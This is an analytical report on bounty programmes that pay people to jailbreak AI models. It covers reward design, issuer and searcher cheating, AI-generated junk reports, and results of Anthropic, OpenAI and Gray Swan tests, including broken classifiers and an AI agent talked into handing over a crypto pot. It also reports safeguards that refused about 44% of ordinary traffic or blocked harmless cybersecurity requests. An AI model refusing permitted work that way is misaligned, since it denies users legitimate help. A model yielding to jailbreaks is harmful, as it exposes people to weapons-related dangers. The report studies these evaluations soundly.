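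Even that comparison makes OpenAI's reward look better than it is, because companies actually paid the $57 million to searchers on HackerOne, whereas a single reward for a universal jailbreak may never be paid. But HackerOne's users have repeatedly said in surveys that learning new skills motivates them more than money does, so an interesting target may attract people whom the reward alone would not.

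### Resale, collusion and planted flaws

A reward can also tempt people to cheat. A searcher who has reported a flaw can also sell it to criminals, who may pay to use it briefly before the issuer repairs it. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if anyone exploited the flaw before the repair was ready. This discourages resale only if the withheld part exceeds what criminals would pay. The issuer can't withhold the whole reward, or people would have no reason to report flaws already for sale on the black market. An honest searcher would also lose the withheld part if a criminal independently found and used the same flaw.

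Issuers can't always solve the problem by paying more. In 2015 Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer at HackerOne, wrote in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that buyers who want flaws for attacks can outspend those who want to repair them. She also argued that defenders should limit what they pay, because if companies openly offered six-figure sums for individual flaws, developers would quit their jobs to hunt for them and nobody would be left to fix them. Google's maximum has since passed $100,000, but its average payment for a Tier 0 flaw after the rise was only about $16,600, so its program hasn't really tested her argument.

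Searchers can also agree to wait for a higher reward. Someone who waits alone risks a rival reporting the flaw first, but an agreement with that rival removes the risk. Ozment proposed keeping the number of searchers secret, so that a group could never be sure it included everyone who was looking. The group also would not know who had taken part in each sale, so it could not identify and punish a member who broke the agreement.

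The issuer may not know how many people are searching either. Ozment suggested letting people pay a lower fee to submit a report if they had registered with the third party running the auction well in advance, for example at least three months earlier. People who found a flaw by accident could still report it without registering, so the count would be incomplete. If the count was low, the issuer could publish an approximate figure to encourage others to join.

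Keeping the number secret may save the issuer money, but it makes the unclaimed reward less useful as assurance.

A third danger is that one of the issuer's own engineers could plant a subtle flaw in the product, have an outside partner report it, and share the reward. Ozment pointed out that a competitor could already bribe an engineer to plant a flaw, but a bounty makes the scheme easier to profit from. He suggested bonuses for engineers whose work proves to have few flaws, legal penalties for those who collude, and sting operations in which security staff pose as dishonest searchers. He did not think these measures would remove the risk completely.

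A rising reward probably makes this kind of fraud more attractive. If the flaw is obscure enough, the engineer and partner can wait until the reward is high to collect it, with little fear that anyone else will find the flaw first. Outsiders would see the claim go unbroken for a long time and then a large payment, just as they would if an honest searcher had finally found a very difficult flaw.

### The shrinking pool of human testers

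Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, said in October 2026 that the pool of people both able and willing to attack the most advanced AI models had shrunk (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

When Gray Swan opened its public contests in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking them. Developers have since made their models more robust. Many targets are now agents that browse the web and take actions, and setting up an attack on an agent requires more technical skill.

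Gray Swan's community grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company. The figure counts people in an online chat channel, so, like HackerOne's accounts, it probably overstates the number actively searching. Gray Swan's business depends on access to good testers, which gives Fredrikson a reason to emphasise how scarce they are. But he also said that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

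If Fredrikson is right, better safeguards reduce the number of people testing them. In the crowdsearch model, a harder target takes more effort to search and lowers each person's chance of success, and both discourage people from trying. A reward may remain unclaimed for longer partly because the AI model is safer and partly because fewer people are searching.

### AI as a searcher

AI could make up for the loss of human searchers, and it has already changed ordinary bug bounties. The clearest example is curl, a free and widely used program for transferring data. Its bounty paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". People had been using AI to write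 reports that looked plausible but described no real flaw, and curl's small team could not keep up with checking them.

Some of the AI reports were good. AISLE's system found five security flaws in the months before the bounty closed and contributed to 24 other changes to the code. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred useful AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Then the quality of the reports improved. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that the "high quality chaos" began around March 2026. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another of his posts, says that the number of reports doubled again and that nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. About 15% to 16% described real flaws, a return to the earlier rate. The project expected to publish close to 50 flaws in 2026, a record.

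curl therefore received more reports after it stopped paying for them. When an AI agent can search for a few dollars, as in the smart contract experiments, curiosity or the chance to advertise a product may be reason enough to look. This fits the crowdsearch model, in which the chance of discovery approaches certainty for any prize if some people can search at no cost. Gersbach and colleagues thought that case less plausible in 2024, because even the best searchers had to put in some work.

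Easier searching also creates more work for whoever checks the reports. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme, one of the two comparison programmes in the study by Wang and colleagues. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google had already warned of the problem in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). While a programme is closed, its record will show no new flaws, even if the software has them.

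Artificial bugs might help issuers sort reports. Gersbach and colleagues suggested that issuers could give priority to reports from people who had also found the artificial bug, since someone who submits invented flaws would probably not have found it. They suggested this because, in an earlier study of the major platforms, fewer than a quarter of reports were valid even before AI could write them.

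The amount of searching is also harder to estimate when AI does much of it. In the crowdsearch model, each searcher has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If a thousand people run the same AI model on the same target, their chances are not independent, and they may all miss a kind of flaw that the AI cannot detect. Maillart and colleagues attributed the value of a crowd to differences between its members, and a thousand copies of one AI model may add less variety than a few dozen people with different skills.

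## Judging a break and making sure the issuer pays

An issuer that judges its own bounty has a reason to reject valid reports, and that reason gets stronger as the unclaimed reward grows. If SecureCompany accepts a break on the first day, it pays $250 and has no long record to lose. If it accepts the same break after 32 days without one, it pays $1,018 and can no longer advertise that sum as unclaimed.

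For a large AI developer, the publicity probably matters more than the money. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers like to boast of models that withstand outside testing, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak hurts them. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

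### Five ways for an issuer to cheat

Schechter had paid little attention to dishonest issuers. Ozment described five ways in which one could cheat.

The simplest way for an issuer to cheat is to refuse to pay, for example by claiming that someone else had already reported the flaw. An issuer can also call a serious flaw minor and pay only a fraction of the reward. Searchers should therefore refuse to take part unless a trusted third party checks the reports, ranks their severity and pays the rewards. The third party knows less about the product than the issuer does, so each report has to include a program that exploits the flaw, which the third party can run to check the report quickly.

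An issuer could also leak an exploit to save money, because Ozment's rule against resale lets the issuer withhold part of the reward once criminals use the flaw. Ozment expected the damage to the product's reputation to outweigh the saving, except perhaps for trivial flaws, which earn small rewards anyway.

Ending the programme early cheats people who have spent time learning the product. Ozment proposed backing the issuer's promise of a minimum sum or duration with escrow, in which a third party holds the promised money and returns whatever is left at the end. The issuer could still get its money back early by having an accomplice report flaws the issuer already knew about until the fund was empty, but it would need a supply of them. If it left them in the product before release, honest searchers might find them and collect the rewards. If it added them in later updates, the sudden run of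 new flaws would look suspicious.

The same accomplice could report a planted flaw whenever the reward grew uncomfortably large, which would reset the reward and so secretly cap it. Ozment thought this would save little, because searchers with valuable flaws would wait for the reward to climb again, and each reported flaw would make the product look worse.

Finally, an issuer could advertise a high starting reward to attract searchers and have an accomplice claim it, but this might drive those searchers away.

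A third party holding the money in escrow can stop an issuer from refusing to pay or abandoning its promise. Leaks and accomplices are harder to prevent, but an accomplice has to identify himself to the third party, who may notice the connection, and the issuer has to explain in its accounts how the money came back. Ozment conceded there was no real defence against an issuer that had stopped caring about its reputation, though he expected searchers to notice other signs of this.

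Planted flaws are probably a bigger problem for AI than for software. A software company has to add flaws or leave them unrepaired, but an AI developer's testers are likely to know of jailbreaks that the developer has not yet managed to block.

### Whether customers are cheated too

Ozment argued that all five tricks harm searchers and that an issuer has no workable way to cheat its customers. This is right when an accomplice triggers a reset, because the lower advertised reward makes the product look less secure than it is.

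Refusing to pay for a valid report harms customers as well as the researcher. Suppose Alice reports a valid flaw after ten days without a break on the $250 schedule, when the reward is $490, and SecureCompany rejects her report. The reward keeps growing, and 22 days later the company announces that $1,018 remains unclaimed. Alice has lost $490, and customers believe that the product has survived for 32 days when it survived for only ten. A leaked exploit harms customers even more directly, because criminals will use it to attack them.

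Customers also lose if searchers merely expect to be cheated. In the crowdsearch example, nobody searched when the reward was below $4,000. If searchers thought they had only a 50% chance of being paid for a valid find, the reward would have to exceed $8,000 to attract anyone. Customers who saw a $7,000 reward go unclaimed would wrongly think that people had tried to earn it.

An issuer could also pay for a break in full, have the searcher sign a confidentiality agreement, and keep advertising the reward as unclaimed. This trick, which is not on Ozment's list, harms only customers. There is no evidence that an AI developer has done this. A third party could prevent it by publishing every payment. But in Ozment's example the third party works for SecureCompany and keeps a rival's flaw secret for SecureCompany, so customers would need to know what the third party had agreed to publish.

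### Searchers who do not check their reports

Searchers have bad incentives of their own. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled why they send in so many invalid reports. A searcher spends time t looking for possible flaws and finds D(t) of them, of which a fraction Φ are real. The searcher can then spend time v checking I(v) of them, and reports everything except those that turn out to be false. This produces

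valid reports = Φ × D(t)

invalid reports = (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v))

The issuer pays a bounty only for valid reports. Checking reports takes time and does not produce more valid ones, so a searcher who cares only about money does not check them.

In the paper's numerical example, one possible flaw in five is real. A valid report is worth 10 units to the issuer, and processing any report costs 1 unit. The issuer does best with a bounty of 2.07 units, which leaves it with 6.93 units from each valid report. Four invalid reports arrive with each valid one and cost 4 units to process, which reduces the issuer's gain to 2.93 units.

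Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. The table shows how much each can increase the issuer's gain, first when all searchers are good at checking and then when a second group is worse at it.

| Policy | Rule | Searchers alike | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Accept reports only from searchers with a high enough share of valid ones | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | Cap the number of reports from each searcher | 55% | 13% |
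| Validation reward | Deduct a sum from a searcher's pay for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward works best with two groups because each searcher can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a threshold applies the same standard to everyone. The rate limit is the riskiest policy, since an issuer that sets it slightly too low can end up worse off than with no policy. None of the three policies helps if the bounty is too small, and strict rules may then drive searchers away. HackerOne, which introduced thresholds and rate limits, reported that its share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25%.

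In the model, the issuer recognises and accepts valid reports. If a real issuer wrongly rejects one, the searcher loses the bounty and, under two of the remedies, also pays a deduction or moves closer to exclusion. This matters more for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because the two sides can honestly disagree about whether a jailbreak is valid. Searchers might therefore not report borderline cases.

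Some issuers have restricted entry instead. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

### Why a jailbreak is hard to judge

A third party can check an exploit by running it, and Hydra's contract pays automatically when its versions disagree. Judging a jailbreak takes more interpretation, partly because the harm comes in degrees. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it.

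The scale would be awkward as a basis for pay. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A searcher who waited for the reward to rise could therefore find that the break had lost its value. A jailbreak also scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty based on this scale would pay less for responsible behaviour.

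Breaks are also hard to judge because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March requires an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent to work at least 50% of the time. But a technique that works only 10% of the time still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The announcement also sets no number of trials. A judge who ran ten trials of a technique with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes and rejecting it.

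People may also disagree about whether an output is harmful at all. On the day the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the evidence as verbal and the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Two weeks later, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the severity was still in dispute. CNAS wanted two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce reported jailbreaks and assess them by a standing procedure.

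Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor but trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block it in more than 99% of cases. Under a bounty, the searcher could have argued that they deserved payment because the company had thought the flaw worth fixing. The company could have replied that its claim covered only universal jailbreaks, and that nobody had found one.

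### What an update does to the record

Ozment's formula counts the time since the last payment and doesn't adjust for updates. If a developer used it and replaced its safeguards on day 30, then on day 32 it could advertise 32 days without a payment, even though searchers had had only two days to try to break the new safeguards. But if the count restarted at every update, a developer that made weekly changes would never build up a long record.

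AI developers have announced when one model replaces another, but they have not said how a record should carry over.

- In May 2025 Anthropic closed a programme that tested its safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4.
- OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its biological-risk programme until 27 July 2026. After that only GPT-5.6 counted, and the company promised to tell its researchers about later changes.
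- Anthropic warned that Fable 5's classifiers might change in response to feedback.

OpenAI has changed its prizes from one model to another. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several different jailbreaks. Its terms for GPT-5.5 had no such prize, only smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. They also covered the model only in the Codex desktop app.

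Updates can make it hard to prove that a break worked. Ozment's third party hands out copies of the software, so it can test an exploit on the version that the searcher attacked. A commercial AI model usually runs on the developer's computers. If the developer changes the safeguards after receiving a report, the jailbreak may fail when a judge tries it, and only the developer can restore the old version. Anthropic promises in its security bounty rules that a report stays subject to the policy in force when the searcher made it. That promise doesn't cover changes to the system that stop the jailbreak from working.

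### Who decides, and who may take part

For now, AI developers mostly judge reports themselves. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's staff sort the reports to its safety bounty, which pays up to $7,500, and the company decides whether to pay and how much. Anthropic runs bounties through HackerOne, but under its security rules it decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Under the same rules, Anthropic will probably close certain reports about Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates if a repair already under way would fix the problem. This may be fair, but a searcher cannot check what the repair would have fixed.

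In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticised this lack of openness. OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were mostly robust, but also suggested that too few people might know about the programme, or that OpenAI might be rejecting reports to save money. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell, because the company did not publish which reports it had accepted or rejected, or why. The author wanted developers to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out dangerous details.

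The post also objected to the 50% rule, since a terrorist group might need a jailbreak to work only once, and to the programmes' narrow scope. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so its six payments don't show how well the models resist them. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists Google's programme as also excluding jailbreaks and DeepSeek as having no programme. Of the 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only 46 had taken extra steps to clarify how people should report AI flaws, and some of those 46 did not pay for reports.

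A narrow test with one prompt, five questions and one product leaves less to argue about than a promise that a model is safe. The risk is that customers will take success on the test as evidence that the model is safe.

OpenAI's biological-risk programme and Anthropic's similar one admit only applicants who can show relevant experience. Anthropic's top reward had reached $35,000 by the time of the post. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it kept entry by invitation so that it could give participants timely feedback. The post proposed letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment with no sensitive information. Selecting participants keeps out much of the noise that Laszka and colleagues modelled, but it also lets the issuer choose who can try to disprove its claims.

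Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks and let searchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and its published statistics would show how often it did so. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive and grade reports and pay bounties with the developers' money. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Unlike Ozment's third party, the clearinghouse would serve several developers, so it would depend less on any one of them.

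Outside organisations already run contests. Gray Swan's new one offers $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models, according to Kahn. But a contest does not oblige a developer to answer reports made outside it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from responding, since a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence.

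### The argument over secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret even after blocking it. The same technique may work on another company's model, and any biological instructions it extracted stay dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements help with a serious risk.

They object to how much the agreements cover. OpenAI's applies to all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's, as they quote it, forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not be paid. The agreements may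 be deterring some capable people. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that OpenAI's programme suited their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask".

Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open. It does not pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the biological programme to government pressure over Fable 5, since the risks seem similarly severe in both fields. The pressure probably mattered, but another possible reason is that software companies can repair the flaws a jailbroken model finds, whereas nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

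Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but allow searchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable time had passed. Someone who relies on an unclaimed reward needs to know only that the issuer accepted a break, and when. Attackers would learn from this that a jailbreak had been possible, but Anthropic already says publicly that people will probably find universal jailbreaks.

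## What jailbreak bounties have found

Most published results of jailbreak bounties come from Anthropic. Nobody earned the top reward in its two-month test in 2024, but in February 2025 participants broke a later version of the same safeguards in less than a week. OpenAI has run three rounds of its biology bounty and appears to have announced no results.

| Programme | Target | Top reward | Searchers and effort | Rule for a break | Outcome |
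|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan championship, September 2024 | 25 anonymised models | $2,000 per model | Open to the public | Three harmful requests answered | The toughest models usually fell within about a day |
| Anthropic invited test, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype safeguards | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | One jailbreak, ten questions | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid in all |
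| Freysa, November 2024 | AI agent guarding a pot of cryptocurrency | The pot, about $45,000 | 195 people, 482 messages | The agent hands over the pot | Broken |
| Anthropic public demo, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer safeguards | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Eight questions | Broken on the sixth day; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic campaigns published in January 2026 | Four later versions of the safeguards | $25,000 to $35,000 | 1,736 hours on the last version | One jailbreak, eight questions | Universal jailbreaks of the first two versions |
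| OpenAI, from July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Selected applicants | One prompt, ten questions | None announced |
| OpenAI, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | Selected applicants | One prompt, ten questions | None announced |
| OpenAI, from April 2026 | GPT-5.5, later GPT-5.6 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Selected applicants | One prompt, five questions | None announced |

### Anthropic's invited test in 2024

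The safeguards in Anthropic's bounties are classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In the 2024 test, the forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications until 16 August 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company received 800 applications, invited 405 people and had 183 active participants. Participants counted as active if they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

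A searcher had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions. The researchers had collected answers from a model without safeguards and used them to write a marking scheme for each question. An AI grader used these schemes to score the searcher's answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the test, searchers could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. They earned more for each additional answer that passed, up to $15,000 per report.

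None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five questions, and the best searcher passed six across several reports.

Nobody earned the full $15,000, but Anthropic paid out $95,000, apparently almost all of it for partial success. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs calibrated against searchers' own accounts of their time. The central estimate implies payments of about $20 an hour, which is low for skilled work.

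One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in the test setup, which let searchers see some text after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count the result as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer relies on the whole system, and the same mistake in a product would help a real attacker just as much.

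The grading was also flawed. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the marking scheme rather than getting around the safeguards. They judged many of the high-scoring answers to be much less useful than the unguarded model's. Searchers had looked for the easiest way to earn the money, which was not always the most dangerous jailbreak.

The biggest limitation was that the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. Because it refused so often, it had fewer chances to give a dangerous answer, and its resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that a usable system would resist them too.

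### Willison's objection to counting only universal jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because they were worried about people without scientific training, who would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works for only a few steps would leave such a person stuck. As an illustration, they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their best searcher's result of six questions out of ten. An attacker who needed detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would then have a 0.6¹⁰ chance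 of getting them, or about 0.6%.

This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues offered their model only as an illustration. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who already knows nine of the steps and needs help with the tenth, because a partial jailbreak may be enough for that person.

The test results partly support Willison. Four reports passed on even the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest, so searchers who pooled their jailbreaks could have obtained passing answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues combined each searcher's reports to account for this kind of attack, but searchers could also share jailbreaks with each other.

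Anthropic's bounty did pay for partial jailbreaks, the gaps that concerned Willison. The headline result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, did not count partial ones.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic published the results of the 2024 test on 3 February 2025 and opened a public demo the same day. For a week, anyone could attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by newer classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues describe an improved chemical-weapons version that increased refusals of ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points. The demo probably used a similar version, which would have made it much more like a real product than the prototype was.

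The rules were also different. The demo had eight questions, arranged as levels, and an automated grader told people immediately whether an answer had passed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that this feedback made the attackers' work easier, because a real criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and blocked new attacks as they appeared.

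Anthropic opened the demo without a prize. Two days later, on 5 February, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did on the sixth and seventh.

On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first success and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By 13 February, Anthropic had judged one of the four winning entries universal and another borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

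Anthropic paid both prizes and gave another $25,000, which its rules did not require, to the two winners who had not qualified for either, bringing the total to $55,000.

In the demo, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. That is within the range Sharma and colleagues estimated for the earlier test, so lack of effort doesn't explain why the 2024 safeguards had survived. Likelier explanations are that the demo used newer classifiers that tolerated more ordinary requests, gave instant feedback and required answers to fewer questions. Anthropic made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

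The participant count may leave out everyone who failed at the first level, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same number it gives for the whole demo. The total hours are also uncertain, because Leike had already quoted 3,700 when announcing the first success.

The grader, a version of Claude, made some mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people resubmitted their answers, and the company regraded the work of two people who had reached the last level without passing it. Because there was a prize for being first, even a short delay from a grading error could have cost somebody $10,000.

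### Anthropic's later campaigns

Anthropic (2025) closed its $25,000 programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025 and moved the participants to Claude Opus 4, but said nothing about what they had found.

The results probably appeared in January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on campaigns against four successive systems. The paper did not name the programmes, but its first two systems protected the same two models.

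The first system had separate classifiers for questions and answers. The second replaced them with one that evaluated each answer together with its question. The third used a small classifier that needed little compute to flag suspicious conversations for a larger one to examine. The fourth used signals from inside the model for the first screening, which took almost no extra compute.

Searchers again had to get the model to answer eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues classed a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

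| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Time reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
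| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

If the first row does describe the May 2025 programme, searchers found four universal jailbreaks of a system whose bounty closed without any public result. Someone following Anthropic's announcements would have learned this about eight months later, and until then could easily have assumed that the $25,000 had gone unclaimed.

The third row shows a reward that went unclaimed on a system people could break. Anthropic had raised the top reward for the two-stage system to $35,000, but nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of it. Expert testers outside the bounty did, according to Cunningham and colleagues, with substantial effort and automated tools.

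#### What counts as universal

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field. All 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in the table, including the one in the final version, meet that definition because each worked on at least six of the eight questions. In their results, however, they called a jailbreak universal only if it worked on all eight.

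The required level of detail also varied. For the two-stage system, they reported that no jailbreak answered every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. For the other three systems, they required only half that much. They therefore did not rule out a jailbreak of the two-stage system that answered all eight questions in half the detail, so the zeros in the third and fourth rows may not mean quite the same thing.

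Neither choice is unreasonable, but each affects whether an issuer can advertise an unbroken record. To judge that record, an outsider would need to know the pass mark as well as the reward.

#### How much work a break took

Counting only the finders' own hours makes the systems look easier to break than they were. In the final version, one searcher found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but all searchers together spent about 1,736 hours on that system. The average search time per high-risk vulnerability was therefore closer to 1,736 hours, though a particularly skilled searcher could expect to need much less.

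Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because the systems had received different amounts of testing. They excluded people who seemed to be using the free access for other purposes. The rate fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last.

The improvement is less certain than those rates suggest, because the last rate depends on a single find. If the final version had been as weak as the first, searchers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, one find is close to the expected number, so the data cannot show that the last change strengthened the safeguards.

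The evidence that the final system was practical is better. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with about 44% for the 2024 prototype. Surviving a bounty is much more impressive when a system refuses so few requests, but an issuer that reported only that the reward went unclaimed would not show this difference.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also ran a bounty before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, the company reported that this bounty and more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned thousands of hours of testing in total, including work by its own staff and by the US and British governments. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

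Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added after Amazon's report blocked even more. The company expected this to frustrate users.

An issuer can therefore keep a reward unclaimed for longer by making its system refuse more requests. A company that sells the system can't make it too restrictive without losing customers, but this limit doesn't apply to a prototype built only for a test.

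### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's tests differed in their moderation rules as well as in the number of questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened for testing on 29 July 2025, had no published rule against triggering moderation. OpenAI added one for the GPT-5 test, which opened on 16 September, and kept it for GPT-5.5. A jailbreak that answered every question but triggered moderation would therefore have met the published conditions in July but not in September.

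The bounty's terms suggest that nobody had broken GPT-5.5 under the rules by 9 July 2026. In April, OpenAI promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the model. On 9 July it raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, although testing of GPT-5.5 had less than three weeks left. OpenAI would have had little reason to double the reward if somebody had already won it, unless it had also started paying for later jailbreaks.

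Other testers have broken parts of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI says that the UK government's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and used manual and automated testing to identify a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI used these jailbreaks to strengthen the systems. This work was not part of the bounties, so it would not have affected any unclaimed reward.

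#### Why the security bounty is different

OpenAI's largest rewards are for software flaws. After the increase in November 2026, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, according to Pogorelec. Bonuses can raise the total to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

As in any ordinary bug bounty, a payment doesn't refute a safety claim. The higher rewards show that OpenAI wants more or better reports, and they would be worth paying even if its products had many flaws.

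Software flaws are also easier to remove than jailbreaks. OpenAI's engineers use its models to search for them and test the repairs, but after the engineers block a jailbreak, a slightly different prompt may still work.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's 2024 championship required far less of participants than the developers' bounties did. To break a model, participants had to get it to comply with any three requests from a short list. The company set aside $30,000 for the first breaks of the 25 models and $10,000 for the ten people who broke the most models.

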